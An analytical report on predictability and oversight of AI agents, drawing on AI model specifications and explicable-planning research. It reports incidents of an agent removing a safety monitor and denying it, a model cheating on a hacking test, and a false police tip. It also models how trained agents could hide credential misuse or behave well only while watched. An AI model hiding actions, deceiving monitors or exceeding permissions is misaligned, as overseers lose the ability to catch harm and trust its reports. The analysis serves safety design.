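Suppose there are ten equally good ways to repair a corrupt package. If an agent always deletes the folder, its monitor is surprised once and recognises the method from then on. If the agent instead picks one of the ten at random each time, its monitor will on average have been surprised by six or seven different methods after ten repairs, even though the work is just as good. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same request can lead to different actions on different days.

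Written rules are one way to reduce this variation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives predictability as a reason for publishing detailed default behaviours. The company argues that users can then anticipate what a model will do without writing instructions each time, and that specific guidance makes the model's responses to similar requests more alike. This is plausible, but the company offers it as a design principle and does not report how much the variation falls.

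Even a consistent agent changes when its developer releases a new version. A person monitoring it who has spent months learning how it behaves may have to start again, and may not know that the model has changed.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version, which OpenAI has since replaced, required an agent to stay within a "scope of autonomy" shared with the user. The scope covered which intermediate goals the agent could pursue, which side effects were acceptable, and when it had to stop and ask. The agent could not go beyond this scope on its own initiative, even if doing so seemed to be in the user's interest. An agent that was asked to repair one test and also tidied forty files would have broken this rule.

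OpenAI said it aimed to prevent damaging misunderstandings and surprises. It also warned against making the scope too narrow, because constant requests for trivial confirmations "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests." To avoid this approval fatigue, the company preferred to settle the important uncertainties at the start. In one of its examples, an agent arranging a user's business trip to London first proposes a list of bookings, a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and then makes the reservations without asking about each one.

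Under a separate rule on side effects, agents were to favour actions that are easy to undo, make backups before irreversible steps, keep their work easy for people to follow, and avoid "bad surprises". OpenAI defined these as "unexpected, durable negative outcomes" that the user might not have meant to allow, which excludes harmless surprises. The developer's packages came back within a minute, so their deletion wasn't a bad surprise by this definition, although it took ten minutes of her time.

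OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives the reason that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The new version puts more weight on what people intend and less on the literal wording of a request. That should prevent some surprises, since many of the worst come from agents that take instructions too literally. It may also cause some, because users can't check an agent's judgement in advance as they can a written rule.

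The rule on side effects also changed, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news article, describes. Agents now need explicit and specific permission for side effects that would burden the user well beyond what the request implies, or that would affect other people more than social norms allow. They should also point out trade-offs between cost, speed and quality where necessary. But users can now override the rule with an explicit instruction, which nobody could do before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets this, though he mentions an AI model's assessment that it changes little in practice because users could already authorise side effects. Many users of coding agents have switched off every prompt they could, so some may well switch off this caution too.

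One of the new examples that Cornelißen (2026) describes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* closely resembles the familiar database script. An agent pays invoices automatically but asks first when a supplier's bank details have changed. The user expects the agent to pay the invoice, so the agent has to notice that the usual action has a new target and point this out. Cornelißen also notes that models should not turn a request made in one situation into a permanent preference. An agent that applied the same principle to permissions would not treat the developer's approvals on the test copy as approval for the live database.

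The new version also has a section on human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI worries about a model that privately decides what someone really wants and so ends up "substituting its own judgment". A model should tell the user about consequences she may have overlooked and then let her decide. This protects her from an agent that acts on its own idea of what is good for her, but each decision takes some of her attention.

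### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), relies more on character and judgement than on rules. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be free to reach unusual conclusions when it thinks about ethics, but to have a very strong default towards behaving in "conventional, expected" ways and respecting values that most people share. They reason that if an argument leads Claude into serious conflict with those values, the argument is probably flawed, however convincing it seems.

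The constitution treats surprise as a warning to the model itself, which is a different reason for conventional behaviour from saving a monitor's time. If an agent is about to do something no one would expect, it has some evidence that it has misunderstood the task or made a reasoning mistake. But the constitution's passage on this is mainly about moral conduct, and it helps much less in choosing between two ways of repairing a software package when neither offends anyone's values.

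### Whether the models follow these rules

Neither document is evidence of what the models do. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, and Anthropic concedes that Claude's outputs might not always live up to its constitution. Claude submitted its false murder tip to the Philadelphia police six months after Anthropic published the constitution. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

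OpenAI gives several reasons why a model's behaviour may not match its written rules. Training may lag behind changes to the rules, it can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also learn to give the right answer in training for the wrong reason, and then behave differently in an unfamiliar situation. Written rules are therefore probably least reliable in unfamiliar situations, which is where people most need them to predict what an agent will do.

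OpenAI has released test scenarios to track the problem, covering as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible with a few examples each. It reports that compliance has improved from one model to the next. These tests can show whether a model usually follows a rule, but OpenAI would have to run each scenario repeatedly and compare the actions to find out whether the model acts the same way every time.

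Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples in the Model Spec are too easy, because several considerations point to the same answer. Changed bank details are an easy case, since almost everyone would want the agent to ask. It is harder to say whether an agent should ask before deleting a folder it can restore in a minute. An agent could handle every easy example correctly and still surprise people in cases like this.

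### When monitors expect different things

Explicable planning requires specifying whose expectations count. Suppose an agent serves a newcomer, who can't explain the folder deletion, and an experienced developer, who can. If the company averages their reactions, the distance for deleting the folder drops from 0.25 to 0.125. With α at 20, the total for that plan falls from 7 minutes to 4.5, below the 5 minutes for replacing one package. The agent deletes the folder and startles the newcomer, although it would have replaced the package if it had modelled only her expectations.

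The company could learn each person's expectations separately, but that takes many labelled examples per person. Zhang and colleagues obtained about 15,000 training samples for the block-building robot from 23 problems, mostly by renaming the blocks. Renaming works when plans differ only in which block is which, but a developer's work is much more varied. A method that needs less data from each person is to ask new users a few questions about their experience and assign them to groups. In Turan's test, the cautious and the strict persona agreed fairly often, so a small number of groups might be enough.

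### When expectations fall behind what agents can do

People base their expectations of an agent on its earlier versions or on how they would do the work themselves. Someone used to watching an agent edit forty files one at a time may be alarmed when a newer model writes a short program that changes them all at once. The new method may be faster and make fewer mistakes. An agent with a high α would keep editing the files one by one, so its user would never see the new method or learn to expect it.

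People's knowledge of written rules can go out of date in the same way. 日本時事新聞 counts eight versions of the Model Spec since May 2024, so a user who read it carefully a year ago may now be wrong about what an agent will do without asking.

### When the expected plan is the dangerous one

People sometimes expect an agent to do something unsafe. Suppose a developer in a hurry expects it to run a script on the live database straight away, which takes one minute. The agent could make a backup first, but that plan takes four minutes, and she can't explain one in five of its actions, so its distance is 0.2. Because the plan is both slower and further from what she expects, the agent won't choose it at any value of α.

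The agent's calculation therefore has to include possible damage as well as the agent's time. If the script has a 1% chance of destroying data that would take 1,000 minutes to restore, the expected damage is 10 minutes. Running the script at once now comes to 11 minutes, while the backup plan comes to 4 + 0.2α. The agent makes the backup if α is below 35, but if a company set α at 40 to spare its monitors every possible surprise, the agent would again run the script without a backup.

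OpenAI's rules on side effects can lead to the same conflict. Backups and trial runs are extra steps that a user may not have thought of, so an agent can cause harmless surprises by being more careful than its user.

### When harmful actions also look normal

A method for meeting people's expectations can also be used to deceive them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a military planner could reverse their method to choose plans that confuse an enemy, and Dragan extended the mathematics of legibility to deceptive movements. The greater danger for someone monitoring an agent is that it could predict what she expects and make a harmful plan look ordinary.

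Training could have a similar effect without any intention to deceive. In the earlier comparison of two agents, 9 of every 10 harmful actions surprised the monitor. If training cut the share of harmless actions that surprise her from 10% to 1% without affecting the harmful ones, the chance that a surprising action is harmful would rise from 0.9% to 8.3%, and checking surprises would become worthwhile. But if the training also made harmful actions look more conventional, so that only 1 in 10 still surprised her, that chance would be about 1%, below the threshold of just under 2%. The monitor would be interrupted far less often, but checking surprises still wouldn't be worthwhile, and even if she checked them all, she would miss 9 of every 10 harmful actions. A company that trains its agents to behave conventionally would have to measure how often their harmful actions still look odd, for instance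 with planted tests, as well as how many false alarms the training has prevented.

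## When an unexpected method is worth the attention it costs

An agent that always does what its monitor expects can't make use of anything it knows that she doesn't. It could instead use the unexpected method and change her expectations by telling her what she doesn't know. When the coding agent asked to delete the package folder, the developer didn't know that the folder held only downloads. She spent ten minutes finding that out, though the agent could have told her in a sentence.

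### The smallest explanation that works

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into an algorithm. The paper represents a person's understanding of a task as a model, which is a list of facts about the current situation, the goal, and what each action requires and does. The robot has its own model, and its plan puzzles the person if it is the best plan according to the robot's model but not according to hers. Model reconciliation means finding the smallest set of true corrections to her model that makes the robot's plan the best one under her model too.

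One example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it drives, or it may topple over. When told to move a block, it picks up the block, tucks its arm, drives and puts the block down. To someone who doesn't know about the balance problem, tucking the arm looks pointless. Telling them that driving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain it.

The algorithm starts from the person's model and tries increasingly large sets of corrections until no other plan looks better than the robot's. In one standard test problem, the two models differed in ten ways, and two or three corrections were enough. In another, the explanation had to include four or five of the five differences, so it was hardly shorter than a full list.

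A short explanation can stop working when the person learns more. Suppose she finds out that the Fetch robot must also lower its body before driving, but doesn't know that tucking the arm does this automatically. She now expects a separate lowering step, and the plan puzzles her again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a longer kind of explanation that still works whatever else she learns about the robot, which suits someone who will supervise the same agent for months.

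The search can be slow. In one problem it took 18 seconds with three differences between the models and nearly two hours with ten. It also requires an exact copy of the person's model, which no coding agent has. A language model can write an explanation in seconds by guessing what the developer doesn't know, but that explanation isn't guaranteed to be sufficient or as short as possible.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on people in a follow-up study. Participants first explained a robot's route to a teammate with an outdated map. Most explanations listed every difference between the maps, but when the researchers asked participants to give as little information as necessary, most listed only the smallest set of differences that was enough to explain the route. Another 27 people then judged routes that a robot proposed, and could give up a few points to get an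 explanation. Those who asked for one mostly judged the route correctly, and most participants said their trust in the robot had grown.

The researchers warned these 27 people of a heavy penalty for accepting a route the robot couldn't follow, but never showed them one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that explanations help people accept sound plans, but it didn't test whether explanations also help people reject bad ones, which matters more to a monitor.

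An agent's statement that a folder is disposable also proves nothing by itself. Anthropic keeps such explanations from its automated reviewer so that they can't sway it. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) offers a partial remedy by letting a robot include explanations as steps in its plan. Some ordinary steps can also explain by showing the person something. Before asking to delete the folder, a coding agent could list the folder's contents next to the file that tells the project which packages to download, so that the developer could check the claim in twenty seconds.

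### Balancing explanation against conformity

Explaining takes time too, and sometimes it is easier to do what the person expects. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, let a robot weigh the two. It chooses the plan and explanation with the lowest value of

length of the explanation + α × extra cost of the plan

The extra cost is how much worse the plan is than the robot's own best plan. The chosen plan must look best to the person after she hears the explanation. A high α makes the robot follow its own best plan and explain it, whereas in explicable planning it made the robot conform to the person's expectations.

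In one demonstration, a robot has to take a photograph inside a collapsed building. Its commander has an old map and expects it to take a route that rubble now blocks. The robot can clear some other rubble and take a route close to the expected one, which requires one correction to the commander's map. Or it can go through a gap where a wall has fallen, which is quicker but requires three corrections.

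The 27 people who judged routes saw plans of three kinds.

| | Robot's own best plan | Compromise | Expected plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of corrections to explain | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Average cost of the plan | 5.5 | 8.5 | 16 |

If these averages described a single task, the robot would choose the expected plan when α was below about 0.13, the compromise when α was between about 0.13 and 0.5, and its own best plan when α was above 0.5.

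People asked for an explanation about as often with the compromise as with the robot's own best plan, because both looked wrong on their maps. The compromise only made the explanations shorter. People asked less often about the expected plans, but still about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues put this down to caution, since points were at stake and people can't easily tell whether a route is the shortest. Only 25 of the cases were compromises and 40 were expected plans, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that a careful monitor will fairly often question even an agent that conforms completely.

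The formula counts the burden that explaining and conforming place on the robot. As Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge, it leaves out the effort of the person who has to understand the result.

### An illustrative rule

A simple rule can include that effort. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. An agent should use an unexpected method if

gain > (review time × value of the monitor's time) + (added chance that another harmful action is missed × loss from that action)

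Suppose an unexpected method saves 60 minutes of work but takes the monitor 5 minutes to review. Each minute of her time is worth 2 minutes of ordinary work, so the review counts as 10 minutes. During the review, the chance that she misses a harmful action elsewhere rises by 0.001. If that action would cause damage worth 20,000 minutes, the added risk is an expected loss of 20 minutes. The total is 30 minutes, which is less than the 60 saved, so the method is worth using. If the damage would be worth 100,000 minutes, the total is 110, and the agent should use the method she expects.

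The report's earlier figures would give an added chance of roughly 0.001. A five-minute review displaces two and a half ordinary reviews of two minutes each. If 2 actions in 1,000 are harmful, there is a 0.5% chance that one of the displaced reviews concerned a harmful action. A monitor who catches one harmful action in five, slightly better than Anthropic's testers early in a session, would then miss 0.001 more harmful actions on average. Distracting a better monitor leads to more missed harmful actions, and one who caught every harmful action she reviewed would miss 0.005 more. Even with the smaller loss of 0.001, the total would be 110. A monitor who is already tired, as in Turan's model, would also do worse on the reviews that follow.

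Deleting the package folder fails this test. It saved the agent 3 minutes compared with replacing a single package. With the smaller loss, each minute of review counts as 6 against the method (2 for the monitor's time and 4 for the added risk), so her ten-minute check counted as 60. If the agent had listed the folder's contents first and she had needed only twenty seconds, the check would have counted as 2, and the deletion would have been worth it.

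### What changes the answer

With the larger loss, a method must save more than 22 minutes for each minute of review it needs. The method that saves 60 minutes is then worth using only if the monitor can review it in less than about 2.7 minutes.

An agent can often shorten the review by making its work reversible. If it tries the new method on a copy of the project, the monitor can check the result instead of having to foresee every side effect. If that takes her 2 minutes, the total falls from 110 to 44. She can also leave the check until she has a quiet moment. Reversibility matters for the gain as well, because the 60 minutes should be net of the damage the method might do. A method with a 1% chance of destroying data worth 10,000 minutes loses 100 minutes on average, so it would need to save more than that to be worthwhile even if reviewing it took no attention.

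The last term in the rule refers to the stakes of the other actions the monitor is overseeing. The same odd method may be fine on a quiet morning but a bad idea while another agent is changing the customer database. An agent usually can't see what else its monitor is responsible for, so the monitor's company would have to set a figure for those stakes, or let her tell her agents when she doesn't want surprises.

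An unexpected method takes less of the user's attention when the agent announces it in a plan than when she discovers it halfway through the task. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, which suggests that people do use this opportunity to object. However, an explanation given in advance may have to be longer. As Chakraborti and colleagues observed, someone who sees a robot drive through a corridor she thought was blocked can work out that the corridor was clear. If she reads about the route before the robot sets off, the robot has to tell her that the corridor is clear.

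Several new methods can also share one review. Suppose the monitor spends 3 of the 5 minutes remembering what the agent is working on and 2 assessing the method. Five separate reviews then take 25 minutes, but one review of all five methods takes 13. With the larger loss, the separate reviews lose 550 in total and the joint review loses 286. If each method gains 60, the total gain is 300, so only the joint review is worthwhile. But the agent has to wait for the joint review, and a monitor who finds four harmless methods in a row may not look hard at the fifth.

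Repeated use makes the biggest difference. In *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior*, Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020) assume that a person is most surprised the first time a robot does something odd, and they discount the surprise with each repetition. Suppose the attention needed for a review halves with each use. The method that took 110 units the first time then takes 55, 27.5 and 13.75 the next three times. After four uses it has taken about 206 units and saved 240. An agent that will need the method every week should therefore introduce it and stick to it, but should avoid it if it will need it only once.

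A company can introduce new methods gradually. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a robot that has just received a software update. At first it uses a few of its new abilities and otherwise works the old way, so that its user isn't startled by all the changes at once.

Kulkarni and colleagues also consider changing the surroundings. In their example, customers in a restaurant expect a robot waiter to drive between two tables, but it can't fit through the gap and has to go round. Two barriers would make the longer route look natural to everyone. The restaurant would pay for them once, whereas an unexplained detour would puzzle each new customer. A software company could similarly mark every folder that its agents may delete and restore. This would take an afternoon, and a newcomer would then understand the deletion as easily as an expert would.

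Familiarity with a method can also be dangerous, as with the database script. Having approved a method before is a reason for a monitor to review it faster only if the agent is using it on the same kind of target, with the same permissions.

### Predictability or results first

People who put predictability first can argue that a clever method helps one task but takes the monitor's attention away from everything else she is watching. An agent can estimate the time it will save much more easily than the chance that she will miss something elsewhere, so an agent that decides for itself when an unusual method is worthwhile will probably use too many. Surprise is also a useful warning only while it is rare, as in the earlier comparison of two agents.

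*Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi and Sreedharan, 2021) offers some evidence for being predictable at the start. In the study, 79 people each supervised a simulated robot for ten rounds. In each round, a participant could spend about three minutes watching the robot or earn extra points by labelling images. She lost points if the robot failed while she wasn't watching. One version of the robot took the route she expected until her trust reached a set level, then switched to its own shortest route. Other versions always took the expected route, always took the shortest, or chose at random.

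| | Average trust in the last round, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Expected route first, then the shortest | 0.74 |
| Random choice | 0.55 |
| Always the shortest | 0.39 |

A robot that always took the expected route built trust even faster, but its average total cost, counting both the robot's own costs and the minutes people spent watching, was 3,170, compared with 156 for the robot that switched. The size of that gap depends on the costs the researchers assigned, since moving through or clearing rubble could count for up to 245 times as much as an ordinary step. The researchers also excluded anyone who had watched three rounds or fewer.

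Part of the saving came from people who stopped watching. In a related simulation, the robot followed the expected plan until trust was at its highest, then used its own plan because the supervisor would probably not be looking. That does no harm if the robot understands its task correctly, as Zahedi and Sreedharan assume. They warn that designers who can't assume this should keep the robot from winning more trust than it deserves. No one can assume it of today's AI agents, so the experiment supports introducing new methods slowly, but not supervising an agent less because it is trusted.

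People who put results first can reply that making an agent predictable makes it less efficient and protects very little. In the rescue experiment, the robot's best plans were almost three times as efficient as the expected ones. The difference should grow as agents find methods that people wouldn't think of. Anthropic's testers refused only 14% of dangerous commands, so an agent that works more slowly to save its monitor's attention may be saving attention she wouldn't have used. It would be better to prevent damage with automated reviewers and restricted permissions, and judge the agent by its results.

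This argument is strong for work that is easy to test and undo, but weaker where the agent might reach the result by breaking a rule. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, once gave a model a hacking test that a setup error had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat. It ran code on an outside service on the open internet to get into the institute's testing systems, and set off a security alert. It did no damage and leaked nothing. Someone who judged agents only by results and damage would have found nothing wrong except a failed test, and would have had no reason to object if the attempt had succeeded.

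### Supervising plans and outcomes

Another proposal is to have people approve a plan at the start and examine the outcome at the end, instead of showing them single actions. Software would handle the commands in between. This gives people questions they can answer. A developer may not know what a long command will do, but she knows whether she wants the database changed today and whether customers can still place orders afterwards. She also makes two decisions instead of fifty, so an unusual method takes her attention only if it is important enough to appear in the plan.

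Some evidence is encouraging. The 27 people in the rescue experiment judged whole routes well, and experienced Claude Code users have moved towards letting the agent work and stepping in when needed. But outcomes can look right when they aren't. People who reviewed finished code missed most of the mistakes that had passed the automatic checks, and the biologists' agent got an acceptable answer from a single fly. A clearer summary may not help, since the display with a checklist made people more confident but not noticeably more accurate.

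A plan that looks right can also go wrong when the agent carries it out. The developer would have approved "test the database script" as a step, and the agent could still have run the script on the live database. People can supervise an agent by reviewing its plans and outcomes only if something else checks that its actions stay within the plan. The case for predictable behaviour is strongest when an action can't be undone, because reviewing the outcome then comes too late.

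### An agent that learns to look ordinary

All these proposals become riskier if developers train agents to avoid surprising people. An agent can avoid the penalty for surprise either by behaving acceptably or by making unacceptable behaviour look normal.

Suppose an agent in training gains 5 points by logging in with a key meant for a different task, because it finishes sooner, and loses 20 points whenever a person notices something odd. If it uses the key openly, she notices half the time, so it loses 10 points on average and ends up 5 points worse off than if it hadn't used the key. If it puts the login inside a long setup script, she notices only one time in ten, so it loses 2 points on average and ends up 3 points better off. Training on these scores would teach the agent to hide the login. Tripling the penalty to 60 points would make the hidden login a net loss too, but only until the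 agent found a script in which she noticed it one time in a hundred.

An agent could also do this deliberately. *Inference of Human's Observation Strategy for Monitoring Robot's Behavior* (2019) raises the possibility of a robot that behaves safely until its supervisor stops watching and then breaks her trust when the stakes are high. To an observer, this robot would look much like Zahedi and Sreedharan's.

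Indirect evidence suggests that the worry is realistic. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it, can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning shows. OpenAI calls this control an imperfect measure of monitorability, meaning how easily an observer can tell from what an agent shows whether its behaviour is acceptable. A model can also have this control without using it to hide anything. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) had already warned that the chance to spot bad intentions in a model's reasoning may be fragile, and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. More generally, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make AI systems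 monitorable are weakening.

### Rewarding accurate notice

One reply is that developers should reward agents for giving accurate advance notice rather than for looking ordinary. Before acting, the agent states what it will do, which files, keys and systems it will use, and what is unusual about the method. Software then compares the notice with a log that the agent can't edit. The agent loses points if the two differ, but not for using an unusual method.

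This changes what the agent gains from hiding the login. Suppose the log records every key and the comparison catches 95% of undeclared ones. With the original penalty of 20, an agent that hides the login now gains 5 points but loses 19 on average. If it declares the key, the monitor or an automated reviewer can refuse it. The folder deletion, which was odd but acceptable, would carry no penalty. The comparison also takes none of the monitor's attention, so it can cover every action.

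The developer couldn't score notices on accuracy alone, because a vague one such as "I may change files and use credentials as needed" will always turn out to be accurate. The developer would have to reward precision as well, for example by deducting points for every file or key that the agent listed but didn't use. Agents would then have a reason to avoid tasks they can't predict in detail, including investigations in which each step depends on what the last one found. Agents that took on such tasks would need to update their notices as they went, and each update could interrupt somebody.

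An accurate notice can still mislead. Model reconciliation looks for the smallest set of true facts that makes a plan look right, and an agent trying to get a bad plan approved would look for the same thing. Several explanations can be equally short, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* cites evidence that people value such explanations differently even when they are equivalent in theory. An agent rewarded for approvals could therefore learn which ones persuade. Chakraborti and colleagues add that a planner allowed to say untrue things could deceive people outright. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) describes a tempting case in which a rescuer's teammate asks about a roundabout route, communication is limited, and a single untrue explanation would satisfy him. A reward for short explanations would encourage an agent to give untrue ones unless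 something checked each explanation.

The reply is still a good one, because software can check whether an agent used the key it named, but no one can check whether an agent that looks ordinary does so for the right reasons. It works best for facts that a log records and worst for an agent's account of its motives. A company that adopted it would still need planted tests, and would have to make sure that the people who judge an agent's notices don't also reward the agent whenever they approve.

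Honest notice also leaves the decision with the monitor. Before running the familiar script, the agent could have told the developer that the script's target had changed from the test copy to the live database. That notice would have been short and accurate, and would have drawn her attention to the one word that mattered. But if the agent had sent her forty such notices that afternoon, she might have approved this one in a second or two as well.
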